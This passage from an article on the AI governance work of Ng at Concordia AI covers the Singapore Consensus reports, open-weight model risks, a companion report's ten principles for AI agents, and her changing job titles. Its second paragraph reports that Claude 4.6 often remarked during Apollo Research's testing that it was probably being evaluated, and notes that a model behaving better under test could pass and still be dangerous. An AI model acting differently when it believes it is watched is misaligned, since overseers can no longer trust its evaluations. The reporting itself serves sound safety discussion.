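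Casper and colleagues paid particular attention to models whose weights anyone can download. They estimated that these were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the capability. A developer cannot recall such a model, and users can remove its safeguards. One of the priorities is therefore to retrain a model for harmful purposes before release, to find out the worst it could do. Concordia AI's later framework with Z.AI also deals with such models.

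Another priority is testing models that can detect when they are being tested. When Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output often included remarks that it was probably being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its results could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. This is a serious problem for Ng's suggestion in her 2024 talk that Chinese regulators could add tests for dangerous capabilities to the algorithm registry. A model that behaves better during tests could pass them and still be dangerous.

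The 2026 report also acknowledges that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. Better science is therefore not enough without stronger incentives to use it. But policy research was outside the report's scope, which probably made agreement easier, since scientists from competing countries can agree that a danger needs study even when they disagree about what governments should forbid.

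#### The companion report on AI agents

In 2026 a companion report to the *Singapore Consensus* set out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision. Developers should design an agent to have only the access it needs for its task, a traceable identity, and auditable records. Before deployment, they should test it under suitable conditions, make it resistant to attack, and check that it remains stable when it interacts with other agents. Once it is running, they should keep monitoring it, be able to interrupt it, make its actions understandable, and maintain human oversight.

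For each principle, the contributors describe relevant rules or guidance from places including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, followed by technical practices in industry. The comparison across jurisdictions is close to Ng's field, though nothing connects her with particular passages. Companies already have tools for some of the principles, but how to manage large groups of interacting agents is still largely a research question.

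### Her positions since 2025

Between the two editions of the *Singapore Consensus*, Ng's title changed from senior program manager to Head of International AI Governance. Concordia AI was using the new title by October 2025, on the page for an event in Singapore where she was to moderate a panel. The change suggests that she was promoted from running projects to leading the organisation's international work.

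The panel was to follow a presentation by Lee on *State of AI Safety in Singapore*, a report that Concordia AI published in July 2025. The report argues that a small country can influence AI safety norms without building the largest models. The panellists were Tse, the law professor Simon Chesterman, and Vanessa Wilfred of IMDA, who was a writing coordinator for both editions of the *Singapore Consensus*. They were to discuss how Singapore works with industry and how it keeps a voice in international debates. The page is only an announcement and does not record what Ng or the panellists said.

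Ng was affiliated with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by April 2025. Her co-authors on the public good paper included Robert Trager, the initiative's co-director, and four other people connected with it. It is unclear whether the affiliation led to the paper or the paper led to the affiliation.

Her profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative still had the older title in July 2026, but the text is almost certainly much older. It mentions 75 experts behind the international scientific report, the number for the interim version of May 2024. The January 2025 edition had 96, so the profile probably dates from between May 2024 and January 2025. The other biographies with the older title are undated, so they are no reason to think she returned to her previous post.

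Ng's exact title in late 2026 is unconfirmed. Her most recent title on record is Head of International AI Governance. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists her at Concordia AI in July 2026 but gives no job titles. It is also unclear which office she works from. The Carnegie Council biography puts her in Beijing, and the Singapore Conference on AI listed her under China in April 2025. Much of her visible work since then has been connected with Singapore, but on the event page, Concordia AI describes only Lee as based there.
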